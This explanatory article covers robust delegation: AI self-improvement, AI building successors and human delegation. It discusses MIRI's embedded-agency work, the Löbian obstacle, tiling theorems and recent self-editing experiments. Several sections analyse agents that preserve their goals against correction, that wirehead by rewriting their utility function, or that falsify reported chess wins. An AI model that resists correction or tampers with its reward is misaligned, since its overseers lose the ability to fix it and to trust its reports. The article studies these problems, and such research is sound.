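# AI self-improvement, AI successor-building and human delegation to AI: how far they are the same problem

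## Three cases and the claim that they are one problem

An agent can create an AI system more capable than itself in three ways. In self-improvement, an AI changes itself, and the changed version replaces the original. In successor-building, an AI makes a separate, more capable AI and may continue to exist alongside it. In human delegation, people build or train an AI and hand work or decisions to it.

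In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that these three cases are forms of a single problem. They called it robust delegation, the problem of getting a more capable agent to reliably serve the goals of the agent that made it. The argument is part of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a longer work on the theory of agents. According to MIRI's page for the work, it first appeared in 2018, a lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and they substantially updated every version in August 2020.

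Two of their terms fit all three cases. The initial agent is the human or AI that decides what the more capable agent will be like. The successor is that more capable agent, whether it is a changed version of the initial agent or a separate system.

### The cases in practice

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a plain example of an AI changing itself. The researchers gave an open language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets, and to its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. In one session, the model could run code on the weights up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to read its internal activity or to answer the same problems with and without a proposed edit. The researchers blocked every training method, so the model had to work out each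 new value by reasoning. Near the end of the session, the researchers' software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model then either withdrew the edit or submitted it, in which case the edited model replaced the one in use.

The model withdrew five times in the first eight sessions of this kind. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had never seen. Every session started from the original weights, so these results do not show an edited model editing itself again. Smaller models of the same family did badly at a version of the task in which they alone decided whether to submit. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

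A looser case is AIDE², the subject of Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. AIDE² changes the code around a language model, which governs how the agent searches and what it remembers, while the model stays fixed. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent, used hidden data to grade the ones that ran, and accepted seven. Each accepted rewrite became the agent that the next round edited. But in that run a different agent wrote the proposals. Human engineers had developed it, and it ran on a more capable model. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop self-improvement, but one could equally call it successor-building, depending on how much of the system one counts as the agent.

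*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could train a separate AI. The agent was given a base model (one that has learned to predict text and little else), a target test, internet access and ten hours on a single graphics processor. It got no starter code or training data, so it had to build the training process from scratch and hand in a trained model. The agent itself was unchanged. The base models had four billion parameters or fewer, so the trained model was weaker than the agent in most respects. The benchmark therefore has the arrangement of successor-building but leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a successor may be more capable than its maker.

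In commercial development, people work alongside AI. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* presents a coding model with 40 billion parameters and credits it to a "small team of people and agents". The company's automated research system helped with nearly every part of the work, from training data to infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that does the whole job alone was "not there yet" in mid-2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. It calls this self-improvement although the successor is usually a separate system. The company also warns that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors.

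Human delegation is still the usual way to make AI. A company chooses data, trains a model, tests it and deploys it. It may also write down what it wants from the model, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) did in *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. The cases overlap even here, because several Claude models are listed among the document's authors.

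### Embedded agents

The argument that these three cases are one problem depends on a picture of what an agent is, which Demski and Garrabrant introduce with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is acting in the real world. She is part of what she is trying to influence, she is much smaller than it, and her brain is one of the objects in it.

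Much of the standard theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across them. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because the theory separates the agent from the world.

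An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. It has no clear boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave, and it cannot hold a complete model of its surroundings because they are bigger than it is. Because it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, it can reason about, change or copy itself as it could any other object. People are embedded agents, and so is every existing AI system. A language model's weights are stored in files on a disk, and Fan and colleagues' experiment required little more than write access to those files.

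### The argument

The argument is then that, because the world is big, an agent may be unable to achieve its goals as it is, possibly because it can't think well enough. Because the agent is made of parts, it can make tools, make other agents, or learn and grow. These are useful only if the result is more capable than what was there before. So the initial agent has to decide what its successor will be like, even though it is less intelligent than the successor will be.

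Economists call a milder version of this the principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) hires someone else who knows more about the work and may have other aims. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, each side has all of the power in a different sense, because the initial agent decides exactly what the successor will be but the successor is far more intelligent. The initial agent needs a design that will not use that intelligence against it. Even a well-meaning successor would still have difficulty, since it must learn and respect the goals of something that is, from its point of view, "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology" (an ontology is an inventory of what the world contains).

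The argument depends most on the step from "more capable" to "hard to trust". A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than its designer, but this raises no question about its aims. Fan and colleagues' model could tell a good edit from a bad one because it had graded answers to use, and comparing two scores takes less ability than earning them. Robust delegation is hard when there are no graded answers and the initial agent would have to judge a plan it could not have thought of. How strong the argument is in a given case depends on how much of the delegated work is like that.

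Demski and Garrabrant list these forms that the problem can take:

- The AI alignment problem: a human tries to build an AI that the human can trust to help with the human's goals.
- The tiling agents problem: an agent tries to make sure that it can trust its future selves to help with its own goals. (An agent "tiles" if it builds successors with the same goals and decision rule as its own.)
- Reflective stability under self-improvement, which they describe as a harder version of tiling: an AI has to build a successor more intelligent than itself that is still trustworthy and helpful.

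The AI alignment problem, so described, is human delegation. The rest of the list does not match self-improvement and successor-building one to one. Tiling covers any agent that continues through time, even one that never edits itself. Reflective stability has self-improvement in its name, and MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, a plainer web version of the same chapter, shortens it to "stable self-improvement". But the problem is described as building a successor, which covers both an AI that overwrites itself and an AI that trains a separate system. Reflective stability is the harder problem because the successor must be smarter than its maker, and the definition does not specify whether the two are the same system. Demski and Garrabrant do not seem attached to this particular list either. Earlier in the paper they give another, which consists of an agent that learns over time, an agent that makes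 a significant improvement to itself, and an agent that is just trying to make a powerful tool.

### Why the difference is supposed not to matter

They deliberately treat the boundary of the self as unimportant. They argue that anyone who sees making a successor and keeping one's own goals as separate problems is still thinking like Alexei, whose self stays outside the game and can't be changed by anything in it. Emmy's future self is a physical thing that she can affect now, much as she can affect a robot in the next room. In both cases, she wants some future object to pursue her current goals. They write that, to an embedded agent, the future self "is just another part of the environment".

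Garrabrant argued the point in a comment on the post where the chapter first appeared, abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Robust Delegation* (abramdemski is Demski's user name). He granted that choosing a successor seems a less basic part of being an agent than making decisions or having a model of the world, but said it looks much more basic when described as continuing to pursue the same goals over time. The two feel very different to humans, he said, because humans find it much easier to change themselves than to clone themselves and change the clone, but he did not think that difference was fundamental. Rob Bensinger replied that Demski had added a note saying this to the text.

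The practical difference has largely disappeared for language models as well. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model improved itself by editing a clone of its weights, which it could run and compare with the original. Its own weights never changed during a session, and the clone came into use only when the model submitted it. The researchers also gave the model an explicitly separate copy, which they had damaged by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, so that it solved almost nothing. Using the same tools, the model raised that copy's score from 0% to 33% on unseen mathematics problems.

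This supports Garrabrant on the step from changing oneself to changing a copy, but it is weaker support for anything further. A copy starts with the original's goals and habits. The base models in PostTrainBench start from different training, usually by a different company, and a person who trains an AI is not copying a human mind. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge some of this difference a little later, when they write that an agent that constructs another agent more directly faces the problem of value loading, which is the task of getting a principal's goals into a separate agent that does not start with them.

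### Two sources of difficulty

They give two reasons the problem is hard. One is that an agent, whether human or AI, may not fully understand itself and its own goals. If it cannot specify exactly what it wants, it will struggle to guarantee that a successor will help achieve it.

The other source is the purpose of delegating, which is to avoid doing all the work oneself. A useful successor has to act with some autonomy, and it will learn things the initial agent does not know and use skills the initial agent lacks. The initial agent could remove much of the danger by fixing every move in advance, but then it would already have done the work. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want a formal theory that still holds for an arbitrarily capable successor, and for an agent that learns for so many years that it ends up much smarter than its past self. They worry that a successor might be malicious,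 but they worry more that nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious.

Their example without AI is royal succession. A monarch can choose an heir, appoint the tutors and leave instructions, but the heir will still meet wars and famines that the instructions do not cover, and the monarch will not be there to object. Founders who hope their organisation will keep to its purpose after they leave are in the same position. These examples contain both sources of difficulty but do not reliably include the gap in intelligence, since an heir is seldom so much cleverer than the monarch that the monarch could not have followed the heir's reasoning.

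### Four questions to put to each case

Demski and Garrabrant's open problems in robust delegation include Vingean reflection and corrigibility. Vingean reflection means trusting that a smarter agent will pursue one's goals without being able to predict its actions. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its principal correct, retrain or shut it down. Together with value loading, these problems suggest practical questions for any initial agent. Whose goals should the successor serve? What can the initial agent prove about the successor, learn by inspecting it, or test? What can the initial agent still undo once the successor is at work?

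| | Self-improvement | Successor-building | Human delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goals | the AI's own (in current experiments, the researchers') | the AI's own, or those of the humans who instruct it | the humans' |
| What the initial agent can prove or read | its own code and weights | its plan for the successor, and the successor's code and weights | training data, code and weights |
| What it can test | the edited version against the unedited one | the new system on tasks of the builder's choosing | the system's behaviour before and during use |
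| What it can undo | a return to saved weights, by whoever then has control | retraining or deletion, while the builder has control | retraining, withdrawal or shutdown, while humans have control |

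## Proving from source code that a successor can be trusted

An initial agent can best judge its successor when it writes the successor's program, knows exactly what goal the program should serve, and can reason about both in a formal language. It can then try to prove that the successor is trustworthy before running it. Such a proof would cover every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to test.

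### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an AI of this kind in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine begins with an ordinary problem solver and a set of axioms, which Schmidhuber listed in a later overview of AI, *2006* (2007). The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). A proof searcher then works systematically through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof that the rewrite will increase utility. When it finds a valid pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, even if that destroys the proof searcher.

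According to Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, which he summarised in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), the machine can't settle for a rewrite that merely beats its near neighbours. Before it makes any rewrite, it has to prove that it would gain nothing by searching longer for a different one. The theorem is about the rewrites that the machine does make, and it does not guarantee that the machine will find any. It also requires the machine to reason about what it would do later if it kept its present code, which is harder than it sounds. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, borrows the name but uses tests instead of proofs.)

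### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013. Suppose that an agent acts only on what it can prove in some theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It wants to build a successor that works the same way, taking an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is good. The initial agent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor is supposed to think of things that it can't. So it tries a general argument:

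1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, then the action is good.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be good.

The initial agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It also has to prove the second step in T, but Löb's theorem prevents this, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does. The theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X. The initial agent can therefore accept the successor's proof that an action is good only where it could have proved the same thing without the successor, so it would have to do all of the successor's work in advance.

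Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves X, then X", and that we add to T the assumption that X is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove X. If T does not prove X, adding "X is false" to T produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since assuming that X is false leads to a contradiction, T proves X.

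One might try to add the second step to T as an extra axiom. Fallenstein and Soares worked out the consequences in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof in T that the action's expected utility (the average score over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

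The agent can't use the same reasoning about a successor of the same design. If the agent's makers add an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, where T includes the new axiom, then T proves "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the initial agent would also have a proof in T that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, even though that default was meant to be safe.

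Fallenstein and Soares found that the Gödel machine has the same problem. It can't prove that a rewritten machine using the same theory is consistent. Nor can it easily prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its current theory is consistent either. If that theory were inconsistent, the current machine might approve any policy, including, by luck, the best possible one. Since the Gödel machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a given rewrite would do strictly better.

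### What ten generations cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed a workaround in which each generation reasons in a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove the second step of the argument for a successor that uses T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent and its successors can make only seven rewrites before they reach T₀, where the argument no longer works.

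To allow ten rewrites, the designers have to start the first agent in T₁₀. Its successor reasons in T₉, the next in T₈, and the tenth successor in plain ZFC. The tenth can still act, but it can't approve an eleventh in this way. The designers therefore have to choose the number of generations before the first agent runs, and no later agent can increase it. They also have to accept ten layers of axioms on top of ZFC. This is a modest demand, because the assumption logicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent (that a certain very large infinite set exists) also shows that every theory in the series is consistent.

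A larger drawback is that each successor loses reasoning power, even though the procedure is meant to make the agent more capable. T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent, but T₉ does not. The first successor may be far faster than its maker and far better at finding proofs, but it will never prove some facts that its maker could. The same kind of loss happens at every generation, so by the tenth it has happened ten times.

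The ten theories might run out before the AI has made ten improvements. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone is a special case of rewriting it, because the agent still has to trust whatever it decides next. An agent that had to justify its continued operation this way would use up a theory at each decision. Building a separate successor does not avoid the problem. An AI that stays in T₁₀ can approve any number of successors that reason in T₉, but it can't prove that reasoning in T₁₀ is sound, whether that reasoning is its own in the future or another machine's. Within this model, Demski and Garrabrant are right that the future self has no special status.

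In 2013 Fallenstein found a better series, an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements. An agent using it can justify as many rewrites as it likes. Each theory proves that the next one is reliable, but only for statements of the form "X holds at every time step", where a computer could check X at any given step. One example is "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", asserted for every t. Many claims about total utility can also take this form if later rewards count for less and less, because rewards after a given time can then add only a small, known amount.

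### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed, does not care when, and fully trusts its own later reasoning. At each time step it can press the button or wait, and waiting changes neither its code nor its situation.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will still press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that waiting is fine. But it reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

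Fallenstein and Soares put the example into their formal model. Pressing has an expected utility of 1, waiting has the expected utility of whatever the agent does next, and the default is to press. If the agent's theory T includes the axiom that T's own theorems are true, the agent can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. If the agent uses ordinary ZFC, it can't prove this, so it presses the button by default. The limit that stops the agent from making an obviously safe rewrite also stops it from putting off its task forever. Any way around the Löbian obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

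The paradox needs only an agent with enough trust in its successor's reasoning, so it does not depend much on formal proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein later showed that an agent using it would procrastinate in almost the same way.

### Vingean reflection

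The initial agent needs a justified trust in its successor that does not depend on predicting what the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares named this Vingean reflection in a 2015 paper, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it would be for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents that paper, explains that an agent can reason about smarter successors only in abstract terms, because it would have to be just as smart to foresee everything they would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had called this the Vingean principle.

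Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of someone who plans a driving route to a new city but not every step, trusting their future self to work out the rest. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives an example closer to the hard case. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone follows certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that had to run a whole war would be a different problem, because much of its value would come from strategies nobody had thought of.

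The usual theory of expected utility can't describe this situation because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which actions it will take. The problem is hard because real agents haven't worked out all these consequences, and the theory leaves that out. MIRI's researchers used formal proofs because these were the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

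Demski and Garrabrant say a successful theory must avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning produces is inconsistent, while one that trusts its future self for no reason may be consistent but will put things off forever. When they wrote their survey, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above some threshold.

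### Tiling results for agents that use probabilities

Demski has since worked on agents that maximise expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other agent, given the chance. This definition does not involve proof. An agent tiles if it trusts its later selves in this sense. The paper's agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

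Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start, with a response to everything it might ever observe. If its rewards depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks, the agent can't gain by modifying itself later, because the original policy could have included anything the modified agent would do. They find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has already worked out all its responses leaves its later self nothing to decide.

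They then consider an agent that chooses each action when the time comes. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red as well. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that plans both choices together, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such problems.

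Demski and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what that self will do, so the result partly satisfies the Vingean principle. But the assumptions are strong. A self-modification may change only one later response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, or at least not underestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle.

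A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent whose estimate of that value is slightly wrong. The error carries over into the conclusion without growing, so the agent might prefer a self-modification to staying unchanged by up to the size of the error. The agent becomes stable only if its error shrinks towards zero across all available modifications as it learns.

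These theorems show when an agent has no reason to change itself, but not how it could recognise that a more capable replacement would be an improvement, which was the original difficulty in robust delegation. Demski and colleagues still present tiling as a common framework for AIs trusting later AIs, humans trusting AIs, and AIs trusting humans enough to let humans modify them. But they acknowledge that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before offering significant practical advice on any of these.

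### What the proofs assume

Fallenstein and Soares's model, in which the initial agent can prove things about the successor's code, relies on three assumptions. The successor must have the same goal as the initial agent, or the initial agent must be able to prove how the two goals are related. The initial agent must be able to tell from the successor's code how the successor will make decisions. And there must be a formal language that can express the goal, the code and enough about the world to connect them.

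Self-improvement fits these assumptions best, but only for an AI like a Gödel machine, which has its utility function written in its code and can copy it into the next version. A language model has no such function in its code. Fan and colleagues' model had full access to its weights but could not deduce from them how an edit would change its behaviour, so it had to rely on tests.

In successor-building, the assumptions hold if the AI writes the new system as an explicit program with a stated goal, but not if it trains a neural network, as the agents in PostTrainBench did. Such an agent can read all of its training code and perhaps prove that the code runs correctly. This would tell it little about what the trained network will do, because that depends on billions of numbers whose final values don't exist until training ends.

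Humans who train neural networks are in the same position, and they also cannot write their own goals in a formal language. The first two assumptions fail because nobody can copy a human goal into the network or read the network's goal off its weights. So they have no definite statement to prove, even before Löb's theorem becomes relevant. The theorem is not really their problem anyway, since it restricts an agent that must justify everything within one fixed theory. Fallenstein and Soares, for example, were free to believe that T's theorems are true without proving this in T, so they could argue that their own design was safe.

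Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving AIs to use some form of it whenever they need very high confidence. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes a small working example, a system that may modify itself only if each change comes with a proof. A language model can propose the change and write the proof, and the kernel of the proof checker Lean, a small program, decides whether the proof is valid.

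Amin's system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It accepts a change that gives meaning to expressions starting with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 by multiplication, because a proof shows that programs that already worked, such as (+ 1 2), still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. It can also change its own rules for accepting changes, but only if the change passes a check one level up.

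Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the kernel stays fixed and nothing in the system has to prove that the kernel is sound. A commenter on Demski's post *seeking collaborators* suggested a similar restriction for AI that learns. Researchers would assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and let everything below it become very powerful, giving up full self-improvement to make the proofs easier. But the property Amin's system proves is that old programs still run as they did, and nobody has a similarly exact statement of what it would mean for a neural network to keep serving its principal.

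### Christiano's objection

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Christiano doubted that people needed to solve the problem in advance. He considered an agent, A, that shares our values and estimates every quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is deciding whether to bring about another agent, B, which could be a new AI or a later version of A. A can estimate how well things are likely to go if B exists, just as it estimates any other quantity. It will see that B's existence tends to be good if B has the same goals, and it will take into account any risk in B's design. So A can judge B without a special theory of successors.

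Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could safely leave it to such an AI. He also argued that an agent doesn't need a general principle that its own reasoning is sound, because people have none and trust themselves as far as their experience supports it. An agent could treat its own judgment like a wise colleague's opinion, as strong evidence that can turn out to be wrong.

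This argument depends on A being able to estimate how good B's choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues assumed almost exactly this ability to prove their 2025 theorem. With that assumption, trust between an agent and its later self follows fairly easily, as Christiano expected. We don't yet know whether a real agent would have this ability when B is much smarter than it is. The system that Christiano helped to design in 2013 procrastinates, which is some evidence that replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically provide the ability.

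MIRI concedes in a footnote to its research agenda that an agent that reasoned perfectly about what it had not yet worked out would also reason well about building successors. But human designers make mistakes, and everything later depends on successor-building, so MIRI recommends checking the agent's reasoning about it in particular. Christiano answered that a human-level AI would be as good as people at checking reliability, so the only remaining question was how much people gain by starting early, and he guessed that it was not much.

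Part of Christiano's reason was that he expected few important changes. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as efficient, by which time its earlier design is obsolete. He therefore thought that even in an extreme case, people should worry about tens of changes, not billions. If he was right, a sequence of ten or twenty theories, each weaker than the last, would be nearly long enough, provided that the system moved to the next theory only for deliberate rewrites. He also proposed practical checks, such as having earlier versions of a system monitor later ones.

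Another reply is that an AI can't repair a mistake in its own standards of reasoning. If the designers of the first AI leave out some valid form of argument, the AI will regard it as an error and build successors that reject it too, so the omission could become permanent. Christiano thought this unlikely, because an AI that wants to make accurate predictions will come to accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. He thought people arrived at the rules of logic in much the same way.

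This answer is convincing for reasoning that can be checked against observations, but less convincing for other reasoning. The procrastinating agent predicts that someone will eventually press the button. This prediction is never proved false, because there is always more time, so the agent's record of successful predictions gives it no direct reason to change. It might still learn from tasks with deadlines that putting things off tends to fail, and apply that to the button. Whether it did would depend on how it generalised, and so again on the first design.

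A more basic reason for humans not to rely on Christiano's argument is that it starts with an agent, A, that already shares our values. An AI that changes itself automatically meets the equivalent condition, since it judges the new version by its current goals, but people building their first highly capable AI have no such assurance. If A's goals differed from ours, the rest of the argument would still work, but A would competently choose successors that served its own goals, preserving the original mistake. People also could not rely on A to tell them whether its goals were right, because they would already need to trust it. Christiano did not claim otherwise. He was arguing about priorities, and wanted to work on other parts of AI safety.

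## Whose goals the successor is meant to serve

Christiano assumes that agent A shares our values from the start, so he doesn't have to explain how it got them. In practice, a goal gets into the successor differently in each of the three cases. An AI that improves itself already has its goal and only has to preserve it while other things change. An AI that builds a separate successor may be able to copy its goal into it. People can't copy their goals into an AI, so they have to describe what they want, or reward examples of it, and rely on training to produce a system with a matching goal.

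Demski and Garrabrant concede that value loading arises more directly when an agent builds another agent. They suggest using this difference through "intelligence amplification", which makes the original agent more capable while its values stay the same, so that nobody has to load values into a new agent. This makes sense only if keeping a goal is easier than transferring one. So when they write that there is "no deep difference" between self-improvement and building a successor, they are best read as describing the agent's aim, which may still be harder to achieve one way than the other.

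### Keeping a goal in place

The standard argument that an AI would keep its goal comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would then act against its original goal. An agent that can foresee this has a strong reason to resist the change.

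A more efficient algorithm, by contrast, serves the present goal for as long as the agent runs. Omohundro therefore expected AIs to be eager to improve their abilities, but to study themselves closely first in case a change also altered their goals. He also expected them to write their goals out explicitly, because designers may have left them implicit in an algorithm and later versions would need an exact statement of what to preserve.

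He listed three exceptions, which all arise because the utility function is physically stored somewhere. An agent might have a strange goal about the stored function itself. It might delete rarely used parts of a very large function to save space. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal that desire to its rivals to deter them.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that an AI might spread copies of itself as insurance but would usually still protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. This gives an embedded agent a reason to treat its own future differently from another machine's. But the reason is only that the agent has better evidence about itself, so it would disappear if the agent could inspect the other machine as thoroughly as itself.

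*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step, the paper's agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses its policy or utility function for the next step. It can choose any policy or utility function without penalty. Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it calculates the value of a change, which requires it to score the future with some utility function and predict how it will behave after the change.

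| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy (the result is the same) | seeks it | cares only about surviving to enjoy its new scores |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
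| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will really have | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the highest possible total is 10. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays well, for a total of 5, and would average 0.1 once it stopped trying to win.

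The hedonistic agent values the change at 10, because its new utility function will always give the maximum score, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing well either way, so it calculates 5 with or without the change and may do either. The realistic agent uses its current utility function to value the change, and expects 0.5 from the current move and 0.1 from each later one. The total is 1.4, so it keeps its current utility function.

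Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this holds in general for the realistic agent. Any policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those of its initial policy. The agent would not choose a worse policy, because that would lower the expected score at the moment of choosing. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent will not change its utility function, but that proof requires the agent to modify itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem allows the agent to break ties in any way.

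Under the theorem, the realistic agent preserves the goal it has, which may not be the one its designers wanted. If they made a mistake in specifying the goal, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning. It might also alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this would change its observations but not its utility function. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Fan and colleagues' language model could not work this out from its weights, and such a system might try to preserve its goal and still fail.

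Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up the goal of winning at chess will win fewer games, but it never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has at the time. They argue that Omohundro's kind of argument is about choosing suitable means, and that an agent can do this while changing its ends.

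This objection does not contradict the theorem. The realistic agent refuses the change because its decision rule scores every option, including changes to itself, with its current utility function. It would refuse whether or not philosophers considered that rule a requirement of rationality. But the objection matters for AIs whose decision rules come from training, because such a system's competence alone does not show that it will protect its goals.

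### Copying a goal into a separate system

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that many AIs would decline to build more capable ones, partly because passing a goal to a successor is harder than keeping it, even if the goal is a piece of code. He imagines a paperclip-making AI, AI1, that builds a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 the goal of collecting steel, AI2 may dismantle the hardware that AI1 runs on, so AI1 copies its own objective into AI2 instead. Whether this works depends on how the objective refers to the AI that has it.

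Suppose there is enough wire for 1,000 clips. In the time available, AI1 would make only 100, while AI2 would make all 1,000. If AI1's goal is "clips made by anyone", building AI2 raises its score from 100 to 1,000. If its goal is "clips made by AI1", AI2's 1,000 clips add nothing to its score, and it loses the 100 it would have made from the same wire. Even if the two systems run identical code, AI2's copy of the objective counts only the clips that AI2 makes, so AI2 gains nothing by leaving wire for AI1 and the two are rivals for it.

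This happens because "I" in "clips I make" refers to whichever machine has the goal. AI1 could avoid the rivalry by giving AI2 the goal of increasing the number of clips AI1 makes. AI2 might then fetch wire or design a better machine for AI1. An AI can therefore hand over a goal that refers to itself, but it has to translate the goal first, which it can do only if it can read the goal.

Self-improvement can run into the same problem. Clips made by a rewritten AI1 still count if the "I" in "clips I make" means whatever program is running on this machine. But if it means only this exact version of the code, even a small update creates a rival whose clips don't count.

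Salib expects trained AIs to have self-referential goals by default. A reward for every clip made anywhere in the world would teach an AI very little, so designers have to reward it for the clips it makes itself. But if the AI is the only thing making clips during training, the goals "clips I make" and "clips that exist" earn the same reward. Rewarding an AI for its own work therefore does not determine which of these goals it will learn.

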